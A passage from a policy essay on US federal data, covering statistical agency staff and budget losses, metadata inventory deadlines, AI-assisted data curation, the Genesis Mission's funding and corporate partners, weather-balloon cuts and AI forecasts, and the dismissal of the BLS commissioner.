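The shortage of money long predates the current administration. According to Pierson and colleagues, the budgets of nine statistical agencies with comparable records lost an average of 19% of their purchasing power between fiscal years 2009 and 2026. They also cite an April 2026 USAFacts report that recommends preparing tax statistics for AI and finds that the Statistics of Income division publishes data years late and uses outdated technology. In the Data Foundation's 2024 survey, *Five Years of Progress and the Road Ahead*, chief data officers were increasingly concerned about limited capacity and a lack of guidance.

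The missing guidance had little to do with agency staffing. In December 2021 Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that OMB had still not told agencies how to make data open by default or build their data inventories, as the 2019 law required. Young issued those instructions three years later.

Most of the staff losses are recent, and cuts in appropriations do not explain them. Congress raised the Bureau of Labor Statistics' budget by 0.6% for fiscal year 2026, which is a cut of about 2% after inflation, but the bureau's headcount dropped by 15%. Congress appropriated $315 million for the National Center for Education Statistics for fiscal year 2025, but as of spring 2026 the Department of Education and OMB had agreed to spend only $154 million of it. Several departments also require the secretary to approve contracts above a threshold, typically $100,000, which has delayed even software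 licence renewals.

This complicates the usual remedy, which is for Congress to appropriate money. Neither bill does so. New money would help only if the administration allowed agencies to spend it and to hire. Congress rejected much of the administration's request for substantial cuts in 2026, but the administration has proposed similar cuts at most statistical agencies for 2027.

### How long the work could take

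As a hypothetical example, if a department had 2,000 datasets and each took 10 hours to document properly, the work would take 20,000 hours. A full-time employee works roughly 2,000 hours a year, so a team of five would have to work on nothing else for two years.

The result depends heavily on the estimate of 10 hours per dataset. At 2 hours the team would finish in about five months, and at 40 hours it would need eight years. A short table with a good codebook might take an afternoon, but a large health survey with several redesigns could take weeks. The team would also have to revisit a dataset whenever its questions or codes changed.

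Agencies can shorten the job much more by setting priorities than by working faster. If 200 of the 2,000 datasets accounted for most of the use, the same five people could document those 200 in ten weeks. Young's memo already allows agencies to prioritize in this way.

### The September 2026 deadline

The CDO Council took a similar view of the inventories that agencies had to publish by 30 September 2026. At the end of August it released a 78-page guide to the new metadata standard. FedScoop's *A government data policy deadline is nearing* (2026), published two weeks before the deadline, reported that the guide recommends a phased approach because many agencies would probably need longer. Kirsten Dalboe, who chairs the council, said it would "probably be very difficult" to list every data asset by that date, and that the work may never be completely finished.

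The inventories must now cover data the public cannot see. Many agencies had catalogued little of this data, and Dalboe said they have to give a reason for withholding each asset. This work takes time from the same small teams and does not improve the public files that an AI developer could download.

The guide is a reasonable answer to the worry about agencies missing the deadline. Taka Ariga, a former data leader at OPM who now works at the Data Foundation, praised it for addressing the people who do the work as well as those who write policy. It is a weaker answer to the worry about agencies publishing poor data, because an agency can show progress by listing more datasets even if it fills in only the four mandatory fields for each. A full inventory on 30 September could still have contained very little AI-ready data.

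### What AI can take over from curators

Deloitte and the Data Foundation recommend that chief data officers use AI tools to manage their own data. If AI could do most of the curation, the staff losses would matter much less. Much of this work is reading documents and writing descriptions, which current models do well and quickly. Given a data file and its codebook, a model can draft definitions for hundreds of columns and put them into the new metadata format. It can also write code to check the file's values against the documented ones, or compare ten years of questionnaires and list every change in wording.

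Bowen and colleagues note that statistical agencies have used machine learning for decades to sort people's written answers into occupation and industry codes. The Census Bureau is now developing a language model to translate companies' own records into a common format. Staff currently do that translation, so the bureau can accept direct data feeds from only a handful of large companies. Bowen and colleagues call the newer models "vastly more powerful" than the older tools, but think the newer ones need careful adaptation and review.

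If a model drafted the metadata in the invented department and a person spent 3 hours per dataset checking it instead of 10 hours writing it, the total would drop to 6,000 hours, or about seven months for the team of five. A saving that large is a good reason to doubt that agencies need all their former staff back before they can start.

The checking is harder when the documentation has gaps. A model would probably infer that the 9 in the gender column means "not recorded", since many surveys use 9 that way, and it would usually be right. But one state might have used 9 for something else until 2019, and only the person who cleaned that state's files might have known. If nobody wrote this down, the model could not learn it. Its confident definition could do more harm than an empty field, which the next user would at least know to ask about.

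Agencies can limit this risk by having the model label each definition as copied from the documentation or inferred from the data, and sending only the inferred ones to someone who knows the survey. A small team could process many datasets this way, as long as that person still works at the agency or is willing to answer questions.

NCES had 12 employees in July 2026. The ASA tracks 74 NCES studies, projects and data tools and lists 25 as inactive. Contractors collected most of the agency's data and may remember some of what its former staff knew, but the agency would have to find those contractors and, in many cases, pay them.

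## Do the removals and cuts contradict the call for more open data?

Agencies short of money for their data might hope to get some from the Genesis Mission, the administration's main programme for AI in science. President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025, ten months after the health agencies took their datasets offline. Critics saw the launch as an attempt to build on science that the same administration was cutting, while defenders see the mission as an investment in government data.

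### What the Genesis Mission covers

The order puts the Department of Energy (DOE) in charge of building an American Science and Security Platform. According to its Federal Register text, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the platform will combine the supercomputers at DOE's national laboratories with cloud computing, AI models, robotic laboratories and federal scientific data. Researchers would use it to train foundation models (large models adaptable to many tasks) and to create AI agents that test hypotheses. The goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

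Trump gave DOE 120 days to identify the first datasets, including their metadata and provenance tracking (records of where data came from and what has happened to it since). By July 2026 more than 15 agencies had joined. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists some of their contributions. NASA has over 150 petabytes from telescopes, satellites and other spacecraft. Veterans Affairs will combine health records with genomic data from its Million Veteran Program.

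Veterans' medical records cannot become open government data. The order offers vetted users "secure access" to a mix of open, federally curated and proprietary datasets, so the mission could succeed without publishing much new data. The order therefore does more to meet the demand for AI-ready data than the demand for open data.

At the launch, DOE listed eight companies as collaborators: Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon Web Services. Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data* reported that what they would contribute was still unknown. DOE set up a consortium in February 2026 to organise such partnerships.

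### How much of the money is new, and how much goes to data

The order committed no funding, as McKenzie (2025) reported in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI*. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, expected DOE to redeploy its existing resources. In CSIS's *The Genesis Mission*, Girishankar and Borges warned that some research programmes would lose money to the platform and some scientists would lose computing time.

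In July 2026 the White House announced "more than $5 billion in Federal commitments" but did not break the figure down by agency or year. The amounts below come from the agencies' announcements and from AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), a newsletter of the American Institute of Physics.

| Agency | Amount | Period | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense | over $1.3 billion | fiscal 2027 | Genesis challenges |
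| Defense | over $200 million | fiscal 2026 | Genesis challenges |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | $400 million | four years | 20 automated laboratories |
| DOE | over $250 million | not given | first research awards |
| Interior | about $110 million | fiscal 2025 and 2026 | data and research |
| NASA | over $100 million | "next few years" | not given |
| NSF | up to $100 million | not given | AI-ready datasets |
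| NSF | $83 million | not given | data systems and services |

These add up to about $2.5 billion, half of the headline figure, and it is unclear whether the White House counted all of them. More than half of that is Defense money for fiscal 2027, and Congress had not yet passed that year's spending bills. Interior's share includes fiscal 2025, which ended nearly two months before Trump signed the order. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Highlights Scientific Leadership Supporting the Genesis Mission* (2026) also cites about $405 million in continuing research and data collection, so some of the money now described as support for Genesis may be paying for work already under way.

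Most of the money for DOE's early awards also came out of the department's regular appropriations, according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that broadly supports the mission. The clearest new money is $265 million from the One Big Beautiful Bill, the 2025 tax and spending law, with $150 million for civilian AI in science and $115 million for DOE's nuclear security arm. The administration also asked Congress for $1.2 billion in 2027 for a new DOE office for AI and quantum computing, which would support Genesis, but the responsible House subcommittee left it out of its bill. In Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who leads the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis.

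Only two items in the table are mainly for data: NSF's $100 million for datasets and its $83 million for data systems. Together they come to less than 4% of $5 billion. That share is a minimum, because Interior's money and many of the research awards must pay for some data preparation too.

The dataset programme comes closest to what data stewards have asked for. NSF will pay mainly to improve existing datasets, including their metadata, and not to collect new data. With awards of $2 million to $5 million each, $100 million would fund between 20 and 50 projects. Proposals were due on 4 November, according to Skinner (2026), writing for the innovation-policy group SSTI. But the programme is for datasets that research communities have built, and it does not seem to be meant for agency data such as a badly labelled table of deaths.

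### Critics, defenders and conditional supporters

Ars Technica reported that Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, called the order "a Band-Aid on a giant gash". Raj Korpan had made a similar argument about the AI Action Plan four months earlier, in the Brookings Institution's collection *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (Friedler and others, 2025). The plan relies on NSF to run new AI research labs, expand shared computing for academics and support AI in science. Korpan writes that the administration had meanwhile cancelled more than 1,600 active NSF grants using political criteria and was withholding billions of dollars that Congress had authorised.

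Asad Ramzanali, a former chief of staff in the same White House office, is milder. He told Liu (2026), in *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, that DOE's awards were "a good thing to do", but he worried that they came alongside a proposed 55% cut to NSF, from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion in 2027. NSF replied that its work and DOE's complement each other.

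Congress gave NSF about $8.8 billion for each of 2025 and 2026, so the largest cuts the critics cite are requests that Congress has so far not granted. The cancelled grants and staff losses are stronger evidence because they happened. Girishankar and Borges, who welcome the mission, also write that budget cuts and departures have strained the DOE workforce it depends on.

Defenders can argue that the removals and Genesis involve different kinds of data. The January 2025 takedown was about gender and diversity, and most of the data came back. Genesis covers particle physics, materials, genomes and satellite images. On this view, a government can drop a survey question on gender identity while preparing telescope data for AI without contradicting itself. Defenders can also point out that the order calls for metadata and provenance, which earlier administrations had been slow to pursue, and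 that money is now reaching researchers. DOE announced another $159 million in awards in October (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*).

This defence works well for the scientific data but is weaker for the broader promise of open data. The OPEN Government Data Act makes all federal data open by default, and the March 2026 framework called for "federal datasets" without limiting them to science. An administration that calls for federal data in general can't exclude health and education statistics when its record is assessed.

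A third group, including many data professionals, cares less about whether the policies are consistent than about the opportunity. Statisticians and librarians have asked for better metadata for years with little success, and the request now has political backing because of AI. The Data Foundation and USAFacts both welcomed the administration's plans for roughly this reason. One of DOE's 26 Genesis challenges would digitise eight decades of analogue nuclear records, which would be hard to fund on its own. IFP wants Congress to fund the mission once DOE has set clearer goals. It also wants DOE to keep generating datasets and supporting basic research, because some fields still lack the data or instruments that AI would need.

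NSF's programme shows that the opportunity is real for scientific data, but it is mostly a hope for official statistics. The White House's July announcement does not name the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Labor Statistics or any other statistical agency.

### Are agencies cutting the data that AI developers want?

Whether the removals and cuts contradict the call for more open data depends on what a developer is building. Ending the Department of Agriculture's Mink Survey doesn't affect someone training a model to design new materials, but ending the education and food security series does considerable harm to someone building a chatbot that answers questions about schools or hunger.

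Some of the cuts affect areas where the Genesis Mission plans to use AI. One of its challenges has the CDC and other agencies use AI to detect biological threats from clinical and environmental signals. That requires up-to-date surveillance, and some CDC databases have had unexplained pauses. No one appears to have published a list of the federal datasets that AI developers use most. Agencies could produce a rough list from their download and API logs, and anyone could then compare it with the tracker of terminated collections.

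Weather forecasting allows a closer test because NOAA develops AI itself. In late 2025 it launched a set of global AI forecast models that it promised would improve speed, efficiency and accuracy. Some experts fear that cuts to weather and climate data will make forecasts less reliable, according to AInauten's summary of *Trump cuts to weather data could make forecasts less reliable, warn experts*.

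Some of that data comes from balloons carrying instruments that measure temperature, humidity, pressure and wind as they rise. Brookings' *How politics is weakening America's weather service* (2025) lists disruptions in the administration's first seven months, most of them due to staff shortages. Of 92 balloon stations, five suspended or ended launches (including Omaha, Nebraska, and Kotzebue, Alaska), and six more went from two launches a day to one. If every station normally launches twice a day and all these reductions had applied at once, the country would have lost 16 of 184 daily launches, or about 9%.

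Such a loss could affect an AI forecast in two ways, the first of which is through training. NOAA started with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on about four decades of past weather, and trained it further on its own records. A few months with fewer balloons would hardly change what a model learns from a history that long, though years of reduced coverage might.

The second way matters every day, because each forecast starts from an estimate of the current atmosphere, which NOAA assembles from balloons, satellites, aircraft and ground stations. If the estimate is wrong over Nebraska this morning, the forecast for places downwind may be wrong tomorrow, however good the model is. Satellites and aircraft partly make up for the lost balloon launches, so losing 9% of launches does not make forecasts 9% worse. The effect is probably largest in places with few other observations.

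In October 2025 the remnants of Typhoon Halong flooded villages in western Alaska, where the weather service had earlier cut back balloon launches. Rick Thoman, a climate specialist at the University of Alaska Fairbanks, thought the missing data had probably affected the forecast models, but the size of the effect can't be measured from a single storm. The Brookings article predicts that forecasting will suffer but gives no measurements of forecast error. It also reports that NOAA won an exemption from the hiring freeze and permission to fill 126 vacant posts, so the disruption may have been partly temporary.

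NOAA could measure the effect with a method that forecasters have long used. It would choose a period before the cuts, when all 92 stations were launching normally, and run its AI model twice for each day, once with all the balloon data and once without the launches that later stopped. It would then compare both forecasts with the weather that followed. The difference would show how much accuracy is lost without those launches, at least for the kinds of weather in that period. Until someone publishes such a test for these stations, I would treat serious harm to national forecasts as unproven and some local harm as likely.

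### Do silent edits and political pressure make the data less trustworthy?

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it lowered its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Hours later Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and called the figures rigged, without giving evidence.

Other officials made a more careful case. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, pointed to the size of the revisions and argued that new leadership would make the figures more reliable and transparent. The administration gained a better argument in September, when BLS published a preliminary estimate that the country had 911,000 fewer jobs in March 2025 than the agency's monthly survey had indicated. The White House took this as proof that Trump had been right.

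The September figure is a good reason to worry about the monthly survey's accuracy, but it is not evidence of rigging. BLS bases its first estimate on the employers who answer in time and revises it as late answers arrive. Once a year it checks the total against unemployment insurance records, which cover nearly all jobs. Career staff complete the monthly estimate before the commissioner sees it. William Beach, whom Trump appointed commissioner in his first term, called the dismissal groundless.

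There is also no good evidence that anyone has manipulated the figures since. In December 2025 BLS reported a loss of 105,000 jobs in October and an unemployment rate of 4.6% in November, neither of which helped the president. But the dismissal showed staff that their chief could be fired over an unwelcome number. In the FCSM quality framework's terms, that damages integrity even if every figure remains accurate.

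For training AI models, the undocumented edits to health data are the more immediate problem. A developer who combines files from before and after the changes may wrongly split "gender" and "sex" into two variables or wrongly merge them into one. The model would learn the error without any sign of it. The provenance tracking in the Genesis order is the right remedy, and agencies could also apply it to their public files.

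Two checks would do much to settle the question. Researchers could compare the numbers in archived and current files cell by cell, since the published studies of altered data compared only the wording. For employment, they could compare BLS estimates with state insurance records and private payroll data over several years. Honest errors should go in both directions over time, or at least have a technical explanation, so a run of errors that all favoured the president would be much harder to explain.

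### Who pays and who benefits?

Companies are contributing to Genesis, mostly in kind. In July, DOE announced more than $800 million in partner commitments, including $40 million from Google in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models (Department of Energy, 2026). In October, 11 companies committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI (Wilkinson, 2026).

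Credits help scientists who need computing time, but they can't pay a data steward's salary. They also cost the company less than their face value if it has spare capacity, and they bring researchers to its products. In return, according to IFP, consortium members get access to DOE's data, expertise and infrastructure.

Companies make up 157 of the 342 institutions in the first round of awards, more than any other group. But by Skinner's count they lead only 19 of the 278 projects, while universities lead 168 and national laboratories 87. The first round therefore looks more like public research with industrial partners than a subsidy for AI firms.

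There is a good argument for preparing public data even if rich companies use it. One firm's use of an open file doesn't stop anyone else from using it, and the metadata that helps a chatbot also helps a student or a county health office. IFP cites the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures that began at a DOE laboratory. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on it, then made the predicted structures free for researchers everywhere.

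That argument is much weaker when the prepared data is not open. If DOE cleans a dataset and only consortium members can use it, the public has paid for their advantage. Privacy or national security will sometimes justify the restriction. The executive order directs DOE to "maximize public benefit" and to set policies on licensing, trade secrets and ownership of inventions. Much therefore depends on the agreements DOE signs.

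The shrinking of public collections is a separate objection. Genesis did not cause most of the terminations described earlier, and cancelling it would not bring back the education surveys. But an agency with a fixed budget and fewer staff may have to choose between preparing old data for AI and collecting new data. Credits from companies will not remove that choice.

DOE could answer much of this by publishing the partnership agreements and stating, for each dataset it prepares, who can use it and when it will become public. If each agency reported its yearly spending on collection and on AI preparation, readers could see whether one is growing at the expense of the other. Whether AI companies should pay more than they do now would still be a political question. Congress could charge them, but a fee for using open data would conflict with current law, which requires such data to be free of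 restrictions on reuse. Congress could avoid that conflict by taxing the companies and funding the agencies directly.
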